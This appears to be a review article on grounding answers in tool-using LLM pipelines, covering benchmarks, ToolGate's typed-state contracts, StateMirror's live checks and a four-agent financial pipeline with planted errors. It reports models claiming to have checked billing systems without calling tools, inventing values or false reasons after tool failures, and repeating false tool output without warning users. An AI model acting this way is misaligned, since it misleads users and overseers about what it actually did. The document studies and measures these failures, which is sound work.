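# Grounding language model answers in checked intermediate results: methods and measured effects in tool-using pipelines

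## Tool-using pipelines and the claims they cannot support

A large language model generates text from patterns it learned in training. Its parametric memory, which is what it can reproduce from training without outside help, does not include customer ledgers or anything written after the training data ends, such as this morning's prices. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as web search, database queries or a code interpreter. A tool-using pipeline is a program in which a model requests tool calls, receives the results and then writes an answer. Many papers call this an "agent".

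OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a user's question and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and its arguments. The application runs the code. It sends the result back to the model, and the model replies with a final answer or more calls. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything on its own. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The ordered record of calls, arguments and results is the trace of the run.

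By default, the model may answer without calling any tool. If it calls one, the result comes back as text, and OpenAI tells developers that the model "will interpret that string as needed". Nothing in this basic loop compares the final answer with the tool results.

Someone might ask an assistant in a company's accounts department how much a customer owes in overdue invoices. The assistant queries the billing database, which returns two unpaid invoices: one for 1,200 euros that is past its due date, and one for 800 euros with no due date. This evidence supports the answer that 1,200 euros is overdue and another 800 euros is unpaid with no due date on record. But the model could just as fluently write that the customer owes 2,000 euros in overdue invoices. That claim would be unsupported, meaning that the gathered evidence does not support it, whether or not it is true. A claim that the evidence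 does support is grounded.

### How unsupported claims arise

Most papers call such claims "hallucinations", a word with several meanings. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), sorts agent hallucinations by the stage at which they occur. Reasoning hallucinations are flawed plans. Execution hallucinations are reports of steps that never took place, and they include calls to nonexistent tools and calls with invented arguments. The other three types are perception (a distorted reading of the environment), memorization (reliance on stale or false stored information) and communication (bad information passing between agents). The survey's definition covers faulty operations of every sort, not just false statements in a final answer. The taxonomy is still useful here, and the invoice question can go wrong in most of these ways.

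In the simplest failure, the assistant states a figure, and perhaps says it checked the billing system, without having called any tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this on 750 tasks that require a tool, using mock results that contradict the value a model would plausibly remember. The 19 models in the main comparison skipped the call on 12% to 29% of tasks. On another 0.7% to 30% they made the call but left the returned value out of the answer, and on up to 2.4% they added invented details. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the rates have probably changed. The mix of failures is more informative, because it differs even between models with similar overall scores. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini both used their tools correctly on about 79% of tasks, but Qwen skipped the call on 20% and almost never left out a result, while GPT-5.4-Mini skipped the call on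 14% and left out the result on 5.5%. A remedy for skipped calls would therefore help Qwen more.

A model that skips the tool call often answers from parametric memory, but it can also draw on memory after a successful call. For example, the assistant may fill an empty due-date field by assuming the thirty days that many firms give customers to pay, which makes the 800 euros look overdue. The trace shows that the date did not come from the tool, but not where it came from. The benchmark is designed to catch remembered values, but Soni does not claim that it can identify the source of a wrong one.

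The model may also misread a value, most likely when a tool returns something unusable while reporting success. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool for an exact value, then supplied a result that lacked it. In their main test, they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the returned value. On 14.1% of 688 items, it either asserted a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, 45.3% when it reported "ok" with a redaction mark in the value field, and 14.0% when the result simply lacked the necessary field, which is close to the situation of the 800-euro invoice. In some of the failures, the model read missing data as zero or "none". A model could similarly read an empty due date as "due immediately" or "not due".

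In the same experiment, Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering, and the overall rate fell to 0.87%. This suggests that much of the problem came from instructions that gave the model no way to report a gap.

An empty result can also lead to a false answer. If the assistant mistypes the customer number, the database returns an empty list, and the assistant reports that the customer has no overdue invoices. The list shows only that no records matched the mistyped number, so it can't support a claim about the customer.

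An assistant can also state an inference as fact. For example, a tool result lists two unpaid invoices, and the assistant adds them up and calls the total overdue. The amounts and the sum are correct, but nothing in the result shows that the invoices are overdue. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 693 agent runs with human labels, has a category for this error, incorrect factual inference over context. Its 14 categories also include missing tool calls and summaries that misrepresent their source material.

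Finally, a later step can inherit an error from an earlier one. Suppose one model wrongly writes "2,000 euros overdue" in a summary, and a second model uses it to draft a reminder letter, with interest. The letter matches everything the second model received. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed planted errors through a chain of this kind and found them harder to detect as raw figures turned into calculations and then into prose. Tracing a wrong final answer back to the responsible step is also hard. Liu and colleagues define that step as the earliest one whose correction would make the final answer right. The best of 13 models identified it in 41.1% of cases, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors.

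### Grounded and true

*AgentHallu* counts a run as hallucinated when its final answer differs from the correct one. By that rule, "2,000 euros" passes if the second invoice really is overdue. Whether a claim is grounded and whether it is true are separate questions, and the invoice example can supply all four combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "1,200 euros is overdue." The ledger is up to date. | "1,200 euros is overdue." The customer paid yesterday and the ledger does not show it yet. |
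| Unsupported | "2,000 euros is overdue." The second invoice fell due last month, though the tool result gives no date. | "2,000 euros is overdue." The second invoice falls due next month. |

Within each row, the wording and the evidence are the same and only the facts about the world differ. A check that uses only the trace can therefore distinguish the top row from the bottom row, but cannot distinguish the left column from the right. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the two cells where grounding and correctness differ with a model that correctly names Canberra from memory but fails a grounding test, and a response that repeats a wrong temperature from its evidence but passes.

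*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two criteria for hallucination. An answer is a hallucination under *reference faithfulness* if it contains even one claim that the reference text R does not entail. It is a hallucination under *factual correctness* only if some claim contradicts R, or is a specific, checkable claim that is false. A true claim that R neither entails nor contradicts is therefore enough to make an answer a hallucination under the first criterion, but not under the second.

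Whether a judge model, a language model that grades other models' output, is asked about factual correctness or faithfulness changes the results. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with judge models' verdicts. For most pairings of a judge with an answering model, the verdicts agreed better with the human labels when the prompt asked about factual correctness than when it asked about faithfulness. The criticism applies to general-knowledge questions. Valjakka and colleagues exempt tasks where the answer should rest on supplied evidence, and the invoice question is such a task. An accounts department has reason to object to an unsupported "2,000 euros" even when it is right, because the same shortcut will give a wrong figure for some other customer.

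In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a brief of computed facts about a neighbourhood and labelled each claim in their answers by source (the brief or training knowledge) and by correctness. Accuracy alone would not show the source. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) show two runs of a programming assistant that end in the same correct answer, one after searching and reading the files and the other without retrieving anything.

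*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) separately scores two further ways that answers citing sources can fail. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the answer misidentifies it, as when an assistant cites an invoice number that the database never returned. In a content failure, the source exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it, as when the assistant cites the real 800-euro invoice for a due date of 1 March that is not on it. The benchmark counts a claim as hallucinated if either failure occurs. A lookup will usually catch a bad reference, but catching bad content requires reading the source. In the benchmark's research questions, web search removed most reference failures, but content failures stayed common.

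### Five measures that are not interchangeable

The number of unsupported claims per answer is the most direct measure, but it depends heavily on answer length. An answer with 2 unsupported claims out of 20 looks worse by count than one with 1 out of 4, but better by share (10% against 25%). Fan and colleagues report the share of checkable claims that are unsupported. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) also reports whether every checkable claim in an answer has support, and reports that its gains in groundedness partly reflect differences in verbosity.

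**Detection rate** is the share of known errors that a check flags. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its judge models identified 267 of 281 human-labelled errors, or 95%. Those errors include departures from the goal as well as hallucinations, so the figure is not a detection rate for unsupported claims alone. Detection rates also don't measure false alarms, so a checker that flags every sentence would score 100%.

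**Survival rate** is the share of planted errors still present in the final output. It can stay high even when detection is good, because flagging an error does not correct it. One version of Singh and Pawar's pipeline ran its only check after the last stage, so no later step could make a correction. The measure also excludes errors the models introduce themselves.

**Task success** measures whether the system completed the task. In Mo, Chen and colleagues' *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a judge model reads the run and returns success or failure against a list of key points. An answer can cover every key point and still include an unsupported claim. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 32.3% of the runs that resolved their task and 46.6% of those that failed. Sethi and colleagues point out that success scores also treat an invented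 value and an honest report of failure alike, counting both as wrong answers.

**Abstention rate** is the share of questions on which the system declines to answer or reports that the evidence is insufficient. It means little unless we know how many of the questions had answers. It is also poorly suited to partial answers, such as the best reply to the invoice question, in which the system commits to 1,200 euros and abstains on the other 800.

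The following figures, invented for illustration, compare three versions of one pipeline on 100 questions. The detection and survival figures come from a separate batch of 100 planted errors.

| Measure | No check | A check flags errors after the answer is complete | The system declines when evidence looks thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims per answer given | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Detection rate | no checker | 90% | no checker |
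| Survival rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Task success | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The flagging version has an excellent detection rate but delivers the same answers as before. The declining version halves the unsupported claims per answer and answers only 60 questions, so the total number of unsupported claims falls from 200 to 60. But at least 20 questions that used to get a right answer no longer do. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong figure does, which none of the five numbers measures.

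### Where a pipeline can be constrained

A designer can control what may enter the pipeline's state. This state is an explicit store, kept outside the model's free text, of what the pipeline currently treats as known. For example, a rule that every invoice must have a due date would keep out the 800-euro record. A record counts as validated once it passes the stated check, which may concern its form, its source or its truth.

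Later in the pipeline, code can compare figures with their source at each handover, before another model uses them. The designer can limit the synthesis stage, which writes the final answer, to the evidence relevant to the passage it is writing. Or code can insert the values into slots in the model's sentences, so that the model never types "1,200" itself. This prevents the model from miscopying the number, but the model still chooses the word "overdue".

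Other checks run on the finished text. One compares its claims with signed records of the tool calls, and would catch a claim about a database query that never ran. Another requires every name and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. It would reject "2,000" because that number appears in neither invoice, even if both invoices were overdue and the sum were correct. The remaining option is a rule for when the model should decline to answer. In the invoice case, the rule has to let the model report the 1,200 euros while declining to give a verdict on the 800.

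## Admitting tool results to a typed state: ToolGate

In the basic loop, whatever a tool returns goes straight into the text the model reads next. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) is a framework that instead keeps an explicit state, which a tool result can enter only after passing a test written for that tool. The model sees a summary of the state at every step.

### The state, the contract and the update rule

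The state S is a set of entries, each with a key k, a value v and a type σ:

$$S = \{(k_1, v_1, \sigma_1), \ldots, (k_n, v_n, \sigma_n)\}$$

ToolGate takes the initial entries in S from the user's question and the conversation so far. For the invoice question, S might start with (customer, C-1042, customer number). ToolGate does not test these initial entries, although the prompt describes the state to the model as containing verified facts.

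Each tool t has a contract, written {P} t {Q}, modeled on the logic Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct. The precondition P is a yes-or-no test on the state, and the tool may run only if the state passes. The postcondition Q is a yes-or-no test on the state and the tool's result r together.

When the model asks for a tool, the system retrieves ten candidates whose descriptions resemble the request, and a small ranking model scores them. The precondition then removes every candidate that the current state does not allow:

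$$p^*(t) = \frac{p_{\text{rank}}(t)\cdot \mathbf{1}[S_k \models P_t]}{\sum_{t'} p_{\text{rank}}(t')\cdot \mathbf{1}[S_k \models P_{t'}]}$$

Here S_k is the state at step k, and the bracketed term is 1 if the precondition holds in that state and 0 if it does not. A tool with an unmet precondition therefore has no chance of selection, however relevant it looks. After the chosen tool has run, the system computes an acceptance value A, which is 1 if the result satisfies the postcondition and is well formed (wf):

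$$A_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (S_k, r_t) \models Q_t \text{ and } \mathrm{wf}(r_t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The update rule depends only on that value:

$$S_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Update}_t(S_k, r_t) & \text{if } A_t = 1 \\ S_k & \text{if } A_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

A failed result leaves the state unchanged and does not appear in the text that the model reads next. The system marks the tool as failed and tries the next candidate. If no candidate passes, the run ends in failure.

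Liu and colleagues sketch a proof by induction that every state in such a run is well typed and consistent. A rejected result leaves the state unchanged, and an accepted result produces another good state if the contracts are sound. The proof assumes they are, so the guarantee depends on the contracts being written correctly.

The proof also covers only the state, not the final answer. The published algorithm ends the run as soon as the model offers an answer, without comparing that answer with the state. The answers in the paper's worked examples add details that no tool returned. In one, a video search returns titles, links, channels, view counts and running times, and the model's answer adds that the tutorials "cover fundamental concepts and practical applications of machine learning". In the other, a weather tool returns the numbers 72, 10 and 1013 without units, and the answer adds degrees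 Fahrenheit, miles per hour and hectopascals, which are probably right.

### The invoice question under a contract

A contract for a tool that lists a customer's unpaid invoices might look like this, with c for the customer number and i for an invoice in the result:

$$P(S):\ \exists c.\ (\text{customer}, c, \text{customer number}) \in S$$

$$Q(S, r):\ r \text{ is a list, and } \forall i \in r:\ i.\text{customer} = S[\text{customer}],\ i.\text{amount} > 0,\ i.\text{due} \text{ is a date}$$

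The opening state contains a customer number, so the precondition holds and the tool runs. It returns both invoices, but the 800-euro invoice has no due date, which violates the last clause of Q. A is therefore 0, and the state does not change.

The strict rule keeps the 800 euros out of the state, but it also keeps out the 1,200 euros, because ToolGate accepts or rejects each result as a whole. Unless another tool can supply the same invoices, the run fails and the accounts department learns nothing about a debt that is clearly overdue. In the weather example, the system first discards a result containing the temperature and conditions because it lacks a humidity reading, which the user never asked for. A second weather tool has that reading.

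A looser postcondition could accept either a date or an explicit "unknown". Both invoices would then pass, and the state would become:

| Key | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| customer | C-1042 | customer number |
| invoice 1, amount | 1,200 | euros |
| invoice 1, due | 3 November 2026 | date |
| invoice 2, amount | 800 | euros |
| invoice 2, due | unknown | date or unknown |

This is better than an empty field, which the model might fill with a guess. The designer could also have a separate tool compute overdue amounts, with a precondition that requires a real date. That tool could run on the first invoice but not on the second, so only 1,200 euros could enter the state as overdue. The model could still write "2,000 euros overdue" in its answer.

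Empty results are harder to handle. ToolGate's postconditions can require a non-empty result. This rule would catch the mistyped customer number that returns an empty list, but it would also reject the correct empty list for a customer who owes nothing. A test of the list alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### Results on ToolBench and MCP-Universe

Liu and colleagues tested the framework on two benchmarks. ToolBench has more than 16,000 real web interfaces, and its tasks come in three groups: G1 tasks need a single tool, while G2 and G3 tasks combine several. Its pass rate is the share of tasks completed. MCP-Universe connects models to live services, and the test used three of its six domains. The simplest comparison system was ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The strongest was ToolChain\*, which searches through possible sequences of calls. With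 GPT-5.2, the best of the four models in the test, the success rates were:

| Tasks | ReAct | ToolChain\* | ToolGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G1 | 63.5% | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| ToolBench G2 | 65.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| ToolBench G3 | 58.3% | 88.5% | 91.8% |
| Location navigation | 18.9% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| Repository management | 24.2% | 39.4% | 45.5% |
| Financial analysis | 65.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

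ToolGate beats ReAct by a large margin and ToolChain\* by a small one, about three points on ToolBench. On MCP-Universe, its lead over ToolChain\* is wider in percentage points but amounts to only two tasks in each of the repository and financial domains, which have 33 and 40 tasks.

ToolBench also has a win rate, for which judge models compare each solution with a ReAct baseline. With DeepSeek V3.2, ToolGate loses to ToolChain\* on the G3 win rate, 81.3% to 88.8%. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate leads ToolChain\* by roughly 4% to 6% according to the paper's text, but by 2.2 to 3.5 points in its results table. The paper's conclusion also describes a benchmark for deciding when models should refuse to use tools, which the rest of the paper does not present. These inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the smaller differences.

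The ablations are more informative because they show how much each part of the system contributes. With GPT-5.2, the full system averaged 57.0% over the three MCP-Universe domains, compared with 51.5% for ToolChain\* and 36.0% for ReAct. The average fell to 52.5% without the precondition check on tool calls, 46.2% without the postcondition check on results, and 37.6% without any contracts. Nearly all of the gain over ReAct therefore comes from the contracts, and the postcondition check contributes more than the precondition check.

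One likely reason is retrying. When a postcondition rejects an empty result, the system tries another tool, whereas without the check the model continues without a result. Retrying would raise the completion rate without making the model any more faithful to what it found. Comparing ToolGate with a version that only retries after empty results would show how much the rest of the contract adds, but the ablations do not include one.

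ToolGate reports pass rate, win rate, success rate and the number of tool calls, but does not measure unsupported claims. Some MCP-Universe tasks check answers against live data, so success on those tasks is evidence that the checked parts of an answer are correct, but not that every claim in it has support.

ToolGate does not report how often answers contain hallucinations. Its closest measure is a breakdown of rejected tool calls and results. On MCP-Universe, the contracts blocked 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% at the precondition and 11.8% at the postcondition. The largest category, 8.4% of calls, consisted of invented values, such as file identifiers that no earlier step had produced. Another 6.3% returned nothing. ToolGate does not count the usable results that the contracts rejected by mistake. It is also unclear where the system catches invented values, because the published algorithm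 tests the precondition before the model generates the arguments.

### Who writes the contracts

Writing a contract by hand for each tool is slow when a pipeline has thousands of tools. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) used language models to infer contracts from documentation and traces of successful runs. In a test with 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks, agents with inferred contracts completed 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 99.0% for agents with correct contracts. Inferred contracts that were too strict could hide a tool needed for the next step, and those that were too loose let through irrelevant or premature tools.

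The result is encouraging for preconditions, but less so for postconditions. In Contract2Tool, a postcondition lists the information a tool produces, such as an event identifier, but does not test whether the returned identifier is correct.

Contracts also go out of date. An operator may approve a tool by name, and the interface behind that name may later change, so *ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes tying each contract to a specific version of the interface. *Soteria* (2026), a later system that also gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, adds rules over the whole trace, such as requiring every cancellation to follow a lookup of the same reservation.

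### Well-formed false results

The main objection to ToolGate's approach is that a postcondition mostly checks form and range, so a plausible but false result can pass. Suppose the billing database returns 2,100 euros where the invoice says 1,200. The result is a list, the customer number matches, the amount is above zero and the due date is a date. Every clause of the contract holds, so the wrong figure enters the state as a verified fact. Signing the tool's output would not help, because a signature proves only where a number came from.

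A postcondition can check the content of a tool's result if the pipeline has something independent to compare it with. For example, ToolGate's formal appendix describes a tool that lists the files in a directory. Its postcondition requires the returned list to equal the listing that the state already holds for that directory. This check works only because the state contained the answer before the call.

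Well-formed false results occur in practice. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of test environments for tool-using agents, found that a tool in the medical benchmark MedAgentBench returns a message that a request "executed successfully" without writing anything. A postcondition would catch this if it read the record back, but not if it only looked for a success message.

The gap in the contracts would matter less if models were good at spotting such results themselves. In September 2026, Yang, Song and colleagues tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* with 14 models and three tools: web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a code executor. They let each tool run normally and then changed only the part of its output that bore on the answer. For example, they altered the search results for a question about the German chancellor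 to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool output in which the model repeated the false content in its final answer.

When tools returned plausible errors, the mean adoption rate was 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for the summarizing model and 35.5% for the code executor. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because the models adopted the false value 56.4% of the time even on search questions they had answered correctly without a tool. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) took a smaller, 90-question version of the search test and had adoption rates between 48.9% and 59.3%.

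Yang and colleagues did not test ToolGate, but the kinds of error they studied suggest what a contract would catch. When the search results contained an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the models adopted it in only 12.6% of cases. A type check would reject such values, but it would accept an invented name, which the models adopted in 36.9% of cases.

The code executor shows the same pattern. The researchers multiplied or divided each output by a factor of up to two and reversed the sign on half of the problems. Models adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept their sign and 14.7% of those with a reversed sign. A range check can often catch a reversed sign, such as an invoice for minus 1,200 euros, but it would seldom catch a number that is 20% too high. So contracts tend to be best at catching the errors that models already adopt less often, and both contracts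 and models miss the most plausible errors.

An answer that adopts a false tool result is grounded but still false, so making a pipeline follow its evidence more closely would raise the rate at which it adopts false results. Whether that is worse than letting the model use its own judgment depends on how often the tools are wrong. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents given persistently misleading results with matched agents given no evidence, and found that the misled agents could do worse.

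More capable models may not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not for every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite trend for agents whose tool was a graph neural network (a model trained on data about linked items). Stronger language models adopted that tool's output more completely.

Yang and colleagues also tried several remedies on six of the models, whose adoption rate for search initially averaged 75.4%. Instructing the models to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered this to 70.0%. It also lowered the rate from 39.0% to 35.2% for the summarizing model and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling models to compare results with what they already knew lowered the search rate more, to 67.6%, but accuracy on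 correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

Reliability labels reduced adoption about as much as the checking instruction did. When the researchers labeled the search results "low" and told the models to consider the label, adoption fell to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for the label "high". The models therefore still repeated most of the false values. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels made no significant difference. Labeling also requires the search provider to know which of its results are unreliable.

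Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false value included a warning to the user, and one model produced about two thirds of those warnings. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the code runs where they then gave the wrong number.

### Checking a call against the real environment

Preconditions have a similar weakness when they are checked only against the pipeline's own records. If the user mistypes the customer number, that number goes into the opening state, and the precondition "the state contains a customer number" still holds. Looking the number up in the billing system before running the query would expose the mistake.

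*StateMirror*, published in October 2026, applies this idea to coding agents. Before a command runs, the program works out what the command takes for granted, for example that a file exists or that a software package defines a certain name. It then tests each assumption with read-only checks on the live workspace. For a proposed action a in workspace s, the set of failed assumptions is

$$H(a, s) = \{p \in \phi(a) : \psi(p, s) = \text{false}\}$$

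where φ(a) is the set of assumptions and ψ is the check. If H is not empty, the call counts as hallucinated, and the agent receives a warning that names the failed assumption. Where the program can't settle a question, it lets the call through. Nobody has to write a contract for each tool, since the assumptions come from the command itself, but somebody does have to write the extraction rules for each programming language.

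Of the 4,398 coding runs, 1,931 (43.9%) contained a hallucinated call. The sample, drawn from a public collection released in 2024, has 3,560 failed runs and only 838 successful ones, so this share is probably higher than in ordinary use today. In a trial with a recent agent, StateMirror raised warnings in 49 of 385 tasks. More than 85% of the hallucinated calls in the older runs involved files or Python packages, which a program can check with little computation.

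On 2,508 labelled actions from failed runs, the program caught 72.2% of the hallucinated calls, and 94.0% of its warnings were correct. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language-model judges did clearly worse and took more than 17 seconds per action.

The researchers replayed 79 runs up to the point of a warning, then let the agent continue with StateMirror blocking the bad call. Average running time fell by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%. The agents solved 48 of the 79 tasks with blocking and 48 without it. Only these 79 of the 475 runs were affected, so the savings across all runs would be much smaller. The study did not examine the claims in the agents' final answers.

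## Checking figures between stages: a four-agent financial pipeline

A contract on a tool result does not protect against a mistake a model makes later, when it rewrites the result for the next model in a chain. Singh and Pawar built a chain of models, planted wrong numbers near its start, and compared having no check, one check at the end, and a check at every handoff. Far fewer wrong numbers reached the final report when every handoff had a check. In their paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the check at the end could not correct errors.

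### Four agents and 346 planted errors

The pipeline has four language-model agents. The Researcher extracts exact figures from US company filings, the Analyst computes yearly changes and ratios, and the Writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words. The Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. The last three agents receive only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

The questions come from FinanceBench, a set of 150 expert-answered questions about company filings. Singh and Pawar dropped ten that produced no numbers to alter and had a model expand the other 140 into longer assignments. As soon as the Researcher finished, a script changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

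In the paper's running example, Boeing's true cost of goods sold is 63.1 billion dollars, but the Researcher's text gives 71.2 billion. The Analyst uses this figure to derive an increase of 8.3% on the year before. The Writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, with no filing to consult, approves the reasoning. These figures imply that the previous year's cost was about 65.7 billion, so the true figure would mean a fall of about 4%, not the rise the Writer explains. The example is probably an illustration and not a logged run, since the shift from 63.1 to 71.2 is 12.8%, which is below the script's minimum.

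It shows why checking gets harder at later stages. A single lookup right after the Researcher exposes the error. Checking the 8.3% takes two figures and a division, and no line in a filing directly contradicts the phrase "cost headwinds".

### Detection at each stage

In the first experiment, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini with no checks between them, and two detectors read each agent's output. One was a GPT-4o judge that looked for suspicious claims without seeing any source. The other was a program that compared numbers with a reference and allowed a difference of 1%. Their detection rates were:

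| Text checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors' performance dropped most between the Researcher and the Analyst, where raw figures become calculations. The Reviewer had little effect, since it edits the report without transforming it.

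Singh and Pawar interpret the decline as errors becoming invisible, but part of it may be due to errors dropping out of the text, as when the Writer leaves out a number. Every rate in the table is a share of all 346 planted errors, including any that had dropped out. In a later experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report of an unchecked pipeline. The 23.7% of errors that neither detector found at the end may therefore include some that were no longer in the text.

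The judge also had to check figures without the filing. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's altered text to four other models, which caught between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. All four were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts. A jump of several points in a percentage often looks odd, whereas a large company's costs could easily be 15% higher than they are. Newer models would probably score better, but even with better reasoning, a model without the filing can recognize a plausible false figure only if it remembers the true one from training.

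### No check, an end check and gates

The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. A number-matching program again checked the figures, this time with a tolerance of 2%. In one version it ran only after the Reviewer had finished. In another it ran at each of the three handoffs, and when it found a wrong number it attached a correction for the next agent. Singh and Pawar call these checks boundary gates.

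| Measure | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate of planted errors | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Error-free reports | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates' effect on how many errors survived is much too large to be due to chance. With gates, 96 of the 140 reports were error-free, compared with 28 under the end check. "Error-free" appears to mean free of planted errors, since the experiment tracked only those.

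The end check, though, was bound to fail on this measure, because it only attaches warnings to unchecked reports. The 2.3-point difference in survival between the reports with warnings and those without must be variation between runs. The end check differs from the gates both in when the check happens and in whether anything can act on it, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

A fairer test would send the end check's findings to an extra agent that rewrites the report. In the first experiment, the number matcher still flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the Reviewer's text, so this agent would have many findings to work from. Even then, it would have to find and undo everything derived from the false Boeing cost, including the 8.3% and the supply chain story, whereas an early check would correct the cost before the Analyst could use it.

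Singh and Pawar recommend putting a gate at the handoff from Researcher to Analyst first, because that gate flagged 75.4% of the planted errors and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%. The stage-by-stage figures complicate this advice. After that gate, 70.2% of the errors were still present in the Analyst's text. The share fell to 24.6% in the Writer's text, compared with 65.9% in the unchecked pipeline. Many flagged numbers evidently passed through the Analyst, perhaps quoted alongside their corrections, and disappeared only when the Writer composed the report. The gate before the Writer mostly flagged errors that the earlier gate had already flagged, but the repeated warning may have made the Writer leave them out. Singh and Pawar did not test a version with only the first gate, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

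### Why the quality score fell

Only one of the 266 values that the gates flagged was correct, so false alarms do not explain the problem. Singh and Pawar blame incomplete repairs. In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not supply the right one, which left a gap in the analysis. The model that scored quality assessed only internal consistency and had no access to the correct figures. A fluent report based on a false Boeing cost would therefore score higher than a report with the cost missing.

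This explanation is plausible, but some or all of the difference in scores may be due to chance. The gated reports scored 0.23 lower than the unchecked ones, while the end-checked reports scored 0.28 higher, even though the end check did not alter any of them. If two batches produced in the same way can differ by 0.28, the experiment can't establish that gates reduce quality.

The correction rate needs a similar adjustment. Even the unchecked pipeline scored 26.6%, possibly because the correct number appeared elsewhere in the Researcher's text. The gates therefore account for about 27 points of the 54% rate. Singh and Pawar suggest placing the correct value directly in the next agent's input, so that the agent does not have to follow a note about it.

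### Testing the survival formula

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting how many errors get through a chain. Let s_k be the escape probability at gate k, the share of planted errors that this gate does not flag. With n agents there are n − 1 gates, and the prediction is the product of their escape probabilities:

$$P(\text{survival}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

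The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The paper attributes the 5.6-point gap to rounding and reformatting, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which can cause the number matcher to miss a figure.

A larger problem is that multiplying these figures assumes independent misses. If M_k means that gate k misses an error, the correct expression for three gates is

$$P(M_1 \cap M_2 \cap M_3) = P(M_1)\cdot P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdot P(M_3 \mid M_1 \cap M_2)$$

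If the gates missed errors independently, at least one gate would catch 89.4% of the errors. The measured figure is 76.9%, which means the gates tend to miss the same errors. The first gate, after the Researcher, missed about 85 of the 346 errors. Independent later gates would have caught about 48 of those, but the actual ones caught about 5, so about 94% of the errors that escaped the first gate also escaped the others.

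The formula also estimates the wrong quantity. It predicts the share of errors that escape every gate, which was 23.1% (80 errors), but only 16.2% (56 errors) reached the final reports because the Writer omitted some of the wrong numbers. If the 80 uncaught errors had dropped out at the same rate as errors in the unchecked pipeline, about 49 would have remained. That is 14% of all planted errors, which is closer to the measured 16.2% than the formula's 10.6% is. The gated pipeline behaved roughly as if it had one effective check followed by ordinary omissions.

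The escape probability of 89.3% at the last gate is misleading for a related reason, because most of it consists of errors that were no longer in the text the gate inspected. Only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the Writer's text, and the gate flagged 10.7% of all planted errors, or roughly 43% of those present. The same calculation gives about 78% for the gate after the Researcher and 74% for the gate after the Analyst. Prose does make errors harder to catch, but the 89.3% is not good evidence for Singh and Pawar's conclusion that errors are nearly unrecoverable once they are part of a narrative.

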